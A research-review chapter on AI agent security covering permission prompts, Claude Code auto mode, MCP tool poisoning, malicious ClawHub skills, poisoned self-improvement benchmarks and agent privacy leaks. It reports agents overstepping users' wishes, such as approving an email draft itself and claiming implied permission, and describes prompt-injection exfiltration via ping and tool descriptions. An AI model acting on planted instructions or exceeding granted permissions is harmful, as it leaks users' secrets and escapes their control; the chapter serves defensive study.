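Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues tested how well Android's permission prompts worked in *Android Permissions* (2012). They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of the survey respondents said they paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and the researchers saw the same rate when they watched the laboratory participants install apps. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that Android permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions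 allowed.

Android 6.0, released in October 2015, moved the most sensitive requests to the moment of use. An app now had to ask before first using the camera, for example, and the user could refuse and keep the app. This made requests easier to judge, because a user who had just pressed a button to take a photo could see why the app needed the camera. Apps built for older versions kept the old system until 2018, when Google Play began requiring new apps and updates to support the new one. Google later let users limit location access to when an app was in use, and in 2020 it added permissions that last for a single use.

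*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) explains why neither install-time permissions nor prompts at the time of use suit agents. Install-time permissions assume that someone knows in advance what the software will need. Prompts at the time of use work on phones because an app typically needs only a few protected resources. An agent may need many pieces of data for a single request, and if it stops to ask about each one, the user might as well do the task themselves.

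### What "comment on issue 7745" should allow

An expert can examine an Android app's code to see whether the app needs a permission, but an agent's permissions have to be worked out from each request. The table lists permissions for the two GitLab requests from Christodorescu and colleagues, first to comment on issue 7745 and then to summarize it. The first column of permissions is their policy for the comment. The second applies least privilege to the summary in the same way.

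| Action | While posting the comment | While writing the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Open and read issue 7745 | Allow | Allow |
| Write in its comment box | Allow | Refuse |
| Open another issue that 7745 depends on | Refuse | Depends on what the user meant |
| Do anything else in GitLab or the browser | Refuse | Refuse |

GitLab can't enforce this by itself, because the agent works through the user's account and can do whatever the user can. The summary also needs fewer permissions than the comment did, unless the user wants the linked issue included. A system that adds permissions but never removes them would still let the agent post comments while it reads text from strangers.

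Suppose issue 7745 is public, the linked issue is confidential, and the user lets the agent read both. If the agent can also post comments, text planted in the public issue could make the agent copy confidential details into a public comment. Reading the linked issue and commenting on the public one are both reasonable permissions, but together they allow a leak. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore want policies written in a language precise enough for software to work out what a new permission allows when combined with the existing ones.

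### How people answer an agent's requests

Many agents ask the user for permissions instead of predicting them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company's coding agent originally asked before every file change and command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

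Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so developers with something to lose might do better. The decline during sessions fits earlier research on browser warnings, which people notice less the more they see them.

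Developers say they are more careful than this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of an agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

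In the survey, 62% of the developers also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator powers. It is hard to keep such limits while avoiding prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a general-purpose programming language such as Python, whose programs can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) warns that people often disable security that is too burdensome. Saltzer and Schroeder had made ease of use a design principle, called psychological acceptability, for similar reasons.

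One way to reduce prompts is to let users set general rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what they had asked for, including buying travel insurance, reading private messages and publicly announcing the user's trip.

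One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they chose whether the agent could always act, should ask first or could never act.

| Who decided | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent on permissions |
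|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model, with some actions referred to the user | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The group with rules got the weakest protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The group that decided everything case by case approved 40%. Participants in the rules group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

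Yan could not establish why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules were already protecting them. The groups are also not perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited extra participants for only the rules group after the initial random assignment. Nobody could lose real money or privacy, and a user might welcome some of the unrequested actions. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the results suggest that letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily protect them.

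### An exempt command that could leak data

Another way to reduce prompts is to exempt commands that look harmless. Claude Code had a list of such commands in 2025, and a mistake in it caused the security flaw CVE-2025-55284. In the attack described in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the attacker hid instructions in a code file to make the agent read secret keys on the developer's computer and then run ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable.

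Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not before running ping. To reach a computer by name, ping first looks up the name in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System. The name can contain stolen data, and an attacker who controls the server that answers the lookup can receive that data before ping tries to reach the computer.

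Ping was on the list because its normal use is safe. Here, the danger depended on the name the agent told it to look up and the secrets the agent had already read. Removing ping from the list would close this route, but another exempt command might have a side effect that nobody had considered. Limiting all outgoing traffic, including name lookups, would protect against those commands too. Users' own rules for Python are riskier than the ping exemption because they exempt almost every action at once.

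### Letting a model answer for the user

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by another model. The company introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

The agent can read files and edit files in the current project without this check. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the checking model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. This keeps text planted in a web page from reaching the checking model and the agent's explanations from influencing its decision. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first flags. If an action is blocked, the agent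 can try something safer. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides instead.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

Auto mode did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the version of auto mode it tested let through 17% of them. In those cases, auto mode usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched permission checks off, but arguably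 worse for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action.

The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, even with no permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows little about what auto mode added. Trajectory Labs had also developed its attacks against an older model. An attacker who adapts to auto mode may do better, as Nasr and colleagues showed for other defences. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

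Some agents answer Android-style permission prompts on a phone. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) measured how often phone-operating agents granted apps permissions at levels where more approvals meant weaker protection. Averaged across five apps, agents granted 21% of these requests when running on GPT, 24% on Doubao, 60% on Qwen and 64% on Gemini. Android's designers moved prompts to the time of use so that a person could judge them in context, but when an agent answers them, no person may be involved.

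### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu and colleagues propose an assistant that learns each user's preferences and uses them to answer data requests. They first asked 205 people to imagine training a personal AI assistant. Each participant made decisions in 20 scenarios, five of which included requests for unnecessary data. For each item of data, participants could always share it, share it once, refuse it once, or always refuse it.

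None of the participants made the right choice for every item. They protected obviously sensitive data such as social security numbers, sometimes even when the task needed them. They were less careful with vaguer items, and in 89% of cases shared a workspace name that the task didn't require. Participants shared unnecessary items 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the items were necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they knew they were unnecessary.

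Their preferences depended on the subject. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but only 22% of financial ones. Individuals were often consistent within a subject, so the researchers built a system that used each person's earlier decisions and those of similar people to predict whether they would share an item. It was 85% accurate overall and 94% accurate when limited to its most confident predictions. With no earlier decisions from the user, accuracy was 67%.

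At a 6% error rate, the system would still make about three wrong decisions a day for an agent that made 50 data requests a day. Better predictions wouldn't prevent oversharing, because the system learns from what people choose, and people often share data that a task doesn't need. An assistant that predicted their choices perfectly would make the same mistakes without giving them a chance to reconsider.

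### Research proposals and commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. It compares how each system lets a user state a policy, turns it into rules and enforces those rules. Twelve proposals try to reduce users' effort, 11 write policies in a formal language, and 12 enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully does all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

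Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

| Agent | How it handled permissions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Usually asked, but sometimes approved an action itself | Turn off the automatic approvals without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access, such as to a folder | Permanently withdraw folder access within the app |
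| ChatGPT chat | Asked before every action covered by a permission | Approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser | Set rules for what it could do there |
| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional model reviewer | Use the reviewer for some tools but not others |

The Claude chatbot was the clearest case of an interface that gave users less control than it indicated. With the setting on "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, then said that the user's request had implied permission. A draft does little harm, but users would expect a prompt from that label. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' internal code, and Anthropic has since changed its defaults, but the comparison still shows a wide gap between the products and the research. Users generally had to choose between frequent prompts and a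 model whose decisions they could barely see or control.

Some decisions do need the user. In an example from *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), someone emails an agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender could be a cousin or a stranger, and only the user may know which. Janus is a test system that lets researchers give the same agent different permission designs. Brigham and colleagues built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, which can be wrong for a later case.

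User input could greatly improve privacy and security in these tests, and help from a model could make decisions easier. But fatigue changed how well the designs worked, and no design was best in every scenario. Simulated users make it easy to compare many designs under the same conditions, but they can't show how real people behave when tired, so studies like Yan's are still necessary.

### Turning a sentence into a policy

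Progent, one of the 21 proposals, enforces its rules outside the model. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and ordinary code checks every call. For the GitLab task, a rule could allow the comment tool only if the issue number is 7745. If planted text causes the model to attempt a comment on issue 7746, the code blocks the call. The rule language is typed, so software can reject some badly formed rules, such as one that compares an issue number with a date, before they take effect. Users can choose among three responses to a forbidden call.

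Most people won't write such rules themselves. *AC4A* (2026) lets a user type a sentence asking for access to the July calendar, and a language model turns it into a formal permission. The user can review and change the permission before it takes effect. If the agent later needs something the permission doesn't cover, the system shows what is missing.

Permissions can surprise users even when they are correct. If Alice lets an agent read her calendar for October, later grants it access to the whole calendar, and then removes the broader permission, the agent can still read October. AC4A leaves users to notice such overlaps.

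*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out what it would mean for a sentence and a formal policy to match. If *N* is the user's sentence and *P* is the policy, then in every situation the system could reach, and for every action the agent could request,

*N* permits the action if and only if *P* permits it.

The paper calls this mutual entailment. The agent has too much power if *P* permits something that *N* does not, and it can't finish the task if *N* permits something that *P* does not.

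Code can determine what *P* permits but can't reliably do the same for *N*, because ordinary sentences leave things out. The request to comment on issue 7745 doesn't settle whether the agent may tag a colleague, attach a file or correct a typo after posting. A reasonable person might answer yes to all three or to none. The paper identifies three open problems that researchers would have to solve to come close to a guarantee:

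- **Grounding.** The system needs definitions for words such as "sensitive" and "trusted". If a company defines an outsider as anyone without a company email address, a contractor who has one counts as an insider.
- **Checkability.** Comparing a sentence with a policy is easier if users can write only certain kinds of sentence, such as "read my calendar for July". Researchers don't know whether such restrictions can make the comparison reliable enough.
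- **Synthesis.** A translator should come with a limit on how far its policy can differ from the sentence. It also has to update the policy when the request changes, as it does when the GitLab user asks for a summary.

Current translation falls well short of that standard. Yan built a separate program that uses a language model to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user's rules can apply to them. In a test with rules that banned each category in turn, it failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Many of the test tools were deliberately ambiguous, so the error rate in ordinary use could be lower. But Yan did not test tools with misleading descriptions, which a dishonest developer could write.

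Users could check the finished policy, as they do in AC4A, though their record with permission prompts is poor. They may pay more attention to a single policy for a whole task than to a prompt for every command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But they may mostly be rejecting plans that would produce the wrong code, and a dangerous rule could be harder to spot. An experiment could test whether users notice one bad rule in an otherwise sensible policy, much as Anthropic inserted one dangerous command into each coding session.

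## Third-party code: from app stores to agent plugins and skills

A permission rule works only if the tool it covers does what its description says, and strangers write many of the tools that agents use. Browsers and smartphones faced a similar problem with extensions and apps. Their stores came to rely on review before publication, signing, sandboxing and removal. Agent stores have begun to copy these controls, but an agent add-on can do harm through the text it gives the model as well as through its code.

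### How stores came to check apps and extensions

Apple's App Store had all four controls when it opened in July 2008. Apple reviewed every app, iPhones ran only software with an Apple-approved signature, a sandbox kept each app away from other apps' data, and Apple could withdraw an app later. A signature is a cryptographic mark that shows who published a piece of software and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the software is harmless.

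Google's store for Android opened three months later with sandboxing but no review before publication. In March 2011, Google removed more than 50 apps containing malware called DroidDream and deleted them remotely from users' phones. By early 2012 it was scanning apps automatically, partly by running them on simulated phones, and in 2015 it announced that staff were reviewing apps before publication. Browser extensions were also restricted. In 2014, Google stopped Chrome users on Windows from installing extensions from outside the Chrome Web Store, and Mozilla began requiring its signature on Firefox extensions the next year.

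Some malicious code still got through. Google's security report for 2018 found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of Android devices that installed apps only from Google Play, and about eight times as often on devices that also used other sources. Even 0.08% of a billion phones would be 800,000, and Google could count only the apps it recognised as harmful. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) used a broader measure for browser extensions and found that those that contained malware, broke the store's rules or had vulnerable code had affected almost 350 million users.

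Review also fails if a product can change afterwards. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 add-ons for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Developers could change the code on their own servers after Amazon had approved the add-on. The first add-ons for OpenAI's ChatGPT worked similarly.

### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI began letting ChatGPT use third-party plugins in March 2023. ChatGPT received a description of what each plugin did and a list of the requests it accepted, while the plugin's code stayed on the developer's server. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) was probably the first systematic security study of such a platform.

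They treated users, plugins and the platform as three parties that might attack one another or be controlled by an outsider. For each pair, they worked out how one party could use its ordinary powers against the other. They then examined 268 plugins from OpenAI's store and revised their list of attacks whenever a plugin revealed a new kind or showed that one wasn't feasible. The table gives some of the results.

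| Parties | What an attacker could do | Plugins with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's computer | 2 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account with another service | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Collect the user's data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| Plugin and platform | Take control of the chat | 6 |
| Plugin and plugin | Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
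| Plugin and plugin | Take all requests on a topic | 14 |

These figures count plugins with risky features, which may have come from bugs or careless design, not actual attacks. One plugin for managing servers asked users for their passwords or private keys. AMZPRO, which wrote product descriptions for Amazon sellers, had an instruction in its plugin description for ChatGPT to reply only in English. Once a user enabled AMZPRO, ChatGPT replied in English to messages in any language, even if ChatGPT never used the plugin. Expedia's description included an instruction to always use Expedia for travel questions, and ChatGPT did so even though the researchers had also enabled two rival travel plugins.

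OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, but Iqbal and colleagues disagreed. They also learned that at least one plugin developer had reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

They advised designers to look for such attacks early, because fixing them later may mean changing the platform's basic architecture. A platform could host the plugins' code itself so that it could review every update, limit what plugins can reach through permissions, and run each plugin in its own sandbox. All three researchers later worked on IsolateGPT, which tested the sandboxing idea.

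OpenAI replaced plugins with Actions, which have a similar structure and are part of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. It shut down the plugin system in April 2024. In October 2025 it introduced apps for ChatGPT, which connect through the Model Context Protocol.

### The Model Context Protocol and tool poisoning

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers could connect a tool to many agents without writing new code for each. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and sends the harness each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted inputs. The harness adds this text to the model's context, and the server runs whichever tool the model calls.

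In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. Suppose Alice connects her assistant to a server that converts currencies. The tool's description explains the conversion, but it also contains an instruction for the model to read a private file first and include the contents in its request. Alice sees only that her assistant converted some dollars. The description can affect the model even if the model never calls the tool, as AMZPRO's description did, so it can also make the model misuse a legitimate tool from another supplier. A server can also offer a harmless description until Alice has approved it and then change it, which researchers call a rug pull.

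This is a form of prompt injection, but the text comes from software that Alice chose to install. Defences that treat only web pages and emails as untrusted will miss it. In Conseca, for example, the model that writes policies reads the tools' documentation, so a poisoned description could influence the policy.

An MCP server's code is also a risk. If it runs on Alice's computer without a sandbox, it may be able to read her files whatever the model does. A sandbox could contain the code, but it wouldn't stop a poisoned tool description from leading the agent to misuse its own file reader, so Alice needs controls against both.

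Skills combine the two risks. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, includes 703 from public copies of ClawHub, a store for the OpenClaw agent. In 86% of them, the instructions told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting an apparently harmless task. Most of these skills used text to deliver ordinary malware. A few had less conventional aims, such as rewriting the agent's prompt to give it new goals.

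### OpenClaw and ClawHub

OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger first released as Clawdbot, became very popular in early 2026. At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, its skill store. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) estimates that the store grew from 33,399 skills on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June. Growth then slowed, and the store had 68,096 skills by mid-July. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher count for March, based on 48,682 skills collected that month from a public copy of the store.

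Attackers quickly began using it. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security had found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used fake prerequisites to install a program that steals data from Macs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reported that the researcher Paul McCarty had separately counted 386. According to McCarty, Steinberger said he was too busy to address the issue.

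Later counts covered more skills and used different definitions. *ClawdPwned* is an audit of ClawHub. ESET, which sells security software, covered several stores in its *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026). Koc and colleagues published the results of ClawHub's own automated review.

| Who counted | Skills examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 malicious (12%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 likely malicious (2%) |
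| ClawHub, as reported by Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (38%) |
| ESET | 900,000 | Over 3,000 malicious (0.3%) and 25,000 suspicious (3%) |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 | 315 with exploitable mistakes in their code (0.6%) |

The falling share of malicious skills doesn't show that ClawHub became safer, because the store grew, moderators removed some skills, and the later reviews had their own blind spots. One attacker can also change the figures a lot. *ASTELD* (2026), which classifies agents by their risks, attributes 354 malicious skills to a single account. The "suspicious" category is even less precise, since it can include legitimate skills that need broad access.

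Li and colleagues looked for accidental security flaws in skills, not malicious code. One travel skill put a city name directly into a system command, so a hostile email could replace the city with a command that the computer would run. In a sandbox, the researchers exploited 21 of the 22 flaws they tried in skills' own code. They then ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent that read hostile text. The attacker's command ran for 48.5% of the skills, but it reached a flaw in the skill itself for only 5%. In nearly all the other successful attacks, the agent's own command line ran the command before the skill started. Changing how agents pass text to the command line could therefore prevent more of these attacks than repairing individual skills. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so newer agents may obey hostile text less often.

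### ClawHub's response

After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, and with its own reviewer, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One recommended financial products using links that earned money for its publisher. It fetched the links from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change them after users installed the skill. OpenClaw deleted all five when Unit 42 reported them.

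ClawHub also uses SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, found that ClawHub's scanners rarely flagged the same skills. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub rated malicious and SkillSpector flagged 7%, but SkillSpector flagged 75% of those rated suspicious. The scanners look for different things, so a store that relied on either one would miss much of what the other finds. A language model produced ClawHub's ratings, so these figures don't show which scanner is right.

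Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement on 180 skills. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner flagged. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the rates may differ for the whole store.

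ClawHub remains open to publishers, but users can report skills, and moderators can hide listings or ban accounts, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. By September 2026, ClawHub had added a scanner from Tencent, and each skill's page showed an audit result and a risk level. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* warns that a pass is not a guarantee. If a malicious skill gets past these checks, OpenClaw may offer little further protection, since all 16 attacks in the main tests of *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* worked against it.

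### Which app-store remedies carry over

**Curated directories** would let agents install only skills that a reviewer had approved, much as iPhones do with apps, but reviewing every skill would take a lot of work. Of the skills on ClawHub in June, 26,229 dated from March. If each took half an hour to review, that month's skills would have needed about 13,100 hours, or a month's work from around 80 people, not counting updates. At that rate, reviewing only the most popular tenth of the store would take about 3,300 hours and cover 47% of downloads. User feedback can't replace these reviews, because 78% of skills had no stars or comments.

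**Signing** would show who published a skill and whether anyone else had altered it. ClawHub had proposed signing but not introduced it when Koc and colleagues described its checks. Signing alone would not stop a publisher from turning a skill malicious. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that attackers on another store, skills.sh, uploaded harmless-looking skills, waited for people to download them and then turned them malicious to steal credentials. One family of skills had 1.7 million installations, though not necessarily as many victims. The attackers could have signed the harmful versions too. To prevent such attacks, an agent would have to keep using the reviewed version of a skill until reviewers approved an update. Even then, the signature wouldn't cover text that the skill fetches from a website while it runs.

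**Bills of materials** list the components in a piece of software and their versions, so that its owner knows what to fix when someone discovers a flaw. An agent's bill of materials would also need to cover its model, skills, tool servers and their instructions. Li and colleagues could work out exact component versions for only 3,128 skills, and half of these used a component with a publicly known flaw. In 78% of the affected skills, at least one flaw was public before the author published the skill, so a bill of materials could have warned the author immediately. However, input from an agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 3% of the affected skills, so most of the warnings would have been low priority. Authors would also have to act on the warnings, and six months later they had removed the vulnerable component in only 1.7% of cases.

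**Sandboxed trials** run a skill on an isolated computer and record what it does. Zenity (2026), a security company, launched a free service of this kind in August and says it exposes malicious skills missed by scanners that only read the files. But Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller showed in 2012 that an app could evade this kind of testing by recognising Google's simulated phones and behaving harmlessly while running on them. Skills are even harder to test than apps because their effects also depend on the model, the user's request and whatever else the agent has read.

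### Why instructions are harder to review than code

Software can often trace whether outside text can reach a dangerous command in a program, because programming languages have fixed rules, but it can't check English sentences this way. "Sign in before you start" may be a normal step in one skill and part of a theft in another. Legitimate skills may need to set up a login and synchronise the agent's context, and *MalSkillBench* describes malicious skills that present credential theft as the first and the collection of private files as the second.

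Searching for suspicious phrases works badly for the same reason. Li and colleagues searched SKILL.md files for 12 kinds of risky installation instruction. Nearly two-thirds of the skills they flagged matched a pattern for exposing secrets, but that pattern mostly picked up placeholders and security warnings. They checked 93 matches for this and two other patterns and found no real risks.

ClawHub's reviewer instead considers whether a skill's capabilities fit its stated purpose. That should catch a calculator that requests access to email. It helps less with a backup skill that sends files to the wrong place, because backing up files normally involves reading and sending them.

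Reviewing a skill's code can also require guesses about the agent. Li and colleagues had two people independently label 150 possible code flaws. The two labelers disagreed on 30, and more than half of those disagreements were about whether the agent or the person running it would control a particular setting.

### Poisoned benchmarks

Some agents can also pick up flaws from the tests they use to improve themselves. Ken Thompson described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, in which a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) secretly adds a flaw to other programs and to new versions of itself. Inspecting the source code would not reveal the flaw. A simpler attack occurred in 2015, when some app developers used XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools that added malicious code to their apps. The apps then passed Apple's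 review.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tried a related attack on three research systems in which coding agents rewrite their own tools or instructions. Each agent attempts a benchmark, a set of test tasks, and then changes itself to do better. The researchers supplied benchmarks that encouraged insecure code and later gave the changed agents ordinary tasks. In one system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent wrote itself instructions that often made its programs skip checking whether they had connected to the genuine website. Such flaws often survived even after the agent improved itself further on clean benchmarks.

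The attack failed to produce some flaws, and one system became vulnerable only after the researchers changed its internal prompt, which an outside attacker couldn't do. The original prompt asked for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, an approach that may make the attack harder. Checking the agent before its first release would not be enough, because the agent writes the harmful instructions itself later.

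## Privacy: what agents see, remember and pass on

Reviewing an app or a skill before release reveals little about where it will send personal data once people are using it. Researchers learned where smartphone apps sent personal data by tracking it through the apps as they ran. Tracking data through an agent is much harder, because a language model mixes together everything it reads.

### What Android apps sent to advertisers

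In 2010, an Android user could see that an app had permission to read her location and use the internet, but not whether it sent her location to anyone. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010), a modified version of Android, tracked this by labelling data as it left a sensitive source, such as the GPS receiver or the address book. The same label was applied to anything an app copied or calculated from the data, any file that stored it and any message that carried it to another app. When labelled data left the phone, TaintDroid recorded the kind of data, the app and the destination.

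The researchers tried 30 popular apps for a little over 100 minutes in total. TaintDroid flagged 105 connections that carried personal data, of which 37 were clearly legitimate, such as map downloads. The other 68 were potential misuses, from 20 of the apps. Half of the 30 apps sent the user's location to advertising servers without asking, sometimes when no advertisement was on the screen. Seven sent the phone's unique identification number without telling the user. TaintDroid's monitoring slowed a demanding processor test by 14%, but people using the apps barely noticed it.

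TaintDroid tracked data only through direct copying and calculation. An app could evade it by testing a secret value and then writing a new, unlabelled value that depended on the result. TaintDroid also recorded what apps sent but did not block it.

Phone makers took years to add controls of their own. Android added permission prompts at the time of use in 2015. Android 10, released in 2019, stopped ordinary apps from reading the phone's permanent identifiers, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Device identifiers*. On 26 April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking their users, according to Hunton's *Apple's ATT Framework to Go into Effect April 26, 2021* (2021). IAPP's *Apple begins enforcement of App Tracking Transparency framework* (2021) reported that nine German industry groups had complained about the requirement to the country's competition regulator.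 Apple's *About App Privacy Report* describes a feature that shows iPhone users which internet domains their apps contacted in the past seven days. Unlike TaintDroid, the feature doesn't show which data went to which domain.

### What agents collect

Agents raise three privacy problems. They collect more information than a task needs, remember it and combine it with information from other parts of the user's life, and pass it to people who shouldn't have it.

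Agents often get broader access to data than phone apps, which usually ask for one kind at a time. An email agent gets the whole mailbox, and an agent that works through the screen sees whatever is on it. If Alice asks her assistant to find a flight number, it may also come across her doctor's letter and messages from friends who never agreed to let an AI system read them.

In their talk *AI Agent, AI Spy*, Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, argue against building such agents into operating systems. They say this turns the operating system from a fairly neutral manager of the computer's resources into something that pursues goals and is ultimately under its maker's control. Their main example is Microsoft's Recall, which regularly saves screenshots so that users can search their past activity. Signal encrypts messages so that nobody can read them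 in transit, but Recall can capture them once they appear on the screen. It also gathers a user's activity into one store, which is a valuable target for attackers.

Microsoft changed Recall in 2024 after similar criticism. It made the feature optional, encrypted the saved images and required users to confirm their identity before viewing them. It said the images stay on the computer, Microsoft can't see them, and users can exclude particular apps. In 2025, Microsoft announced that agents in Windows would be off by default and run under separate accounts with limited access to files. Apple and Google address broader concerns about AI services by processing some requests on the device and sending others to servers designed so that even company staff can't read the data.

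These changes reduce the risk of theft from the computer or the company's servers. They do less to address Signal's complaint, because a Signal user can't control whether the person they are writing to has turned Recall on. In 2025, Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, using a feature meant for copyrighted video. Encryption and private servers also don't protect data from an attacker who deceives an agent that has permission to read it.

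### Which disclosures are proper

Much of what an agent collects is neither secret nor public. Under contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, a disclosure is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. These norms govern who may receive the information and on what terms. Alice's doctor may send her diagnosis to a specialist who is treating her, but not to her employer. If Alice tells a colleague about her diagnosis in confidence, the colleague shouldn't tell the rest of the office.

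A list of sensitive items can't capture how privacy depends on who receives the information. Even a shopping list, which is harmless to share with Alice's family, may be inappropriate in a message to her manager.

*Capable but Careless*, the study in which an agent shared a biopsy reminder, tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks. In each task, the agent had to write a message that included some items and left out others. Although nobody attacked the agents, 12 of the 15 disclosed a forbidden item in more than half of the tasks, and the average rate was 67.9%. The table shows how much the agents differed.

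| Model | Included everything required | Refused the task | Disclosed a forbidden item when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 42% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 0% | 98% |

Gemini was the best of the 15 agents at including the information the task required, but the worst at leaving out other information. A buyer who compared the agents only on task completion would have chosen it.

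The percentages are useful for ranking agents, but they overstate the risk in ordinary use because the researchers generated the tasks with a program that searched for situations in which other models disclosed too much. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In one test, a user asked the agent to check a to-do list and send Nora a message "with the remaining". Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 unfinished items, including ones about a vet and a plumber. The researchers counted this as a failure, but a human assistant might have taken the request just as literally.

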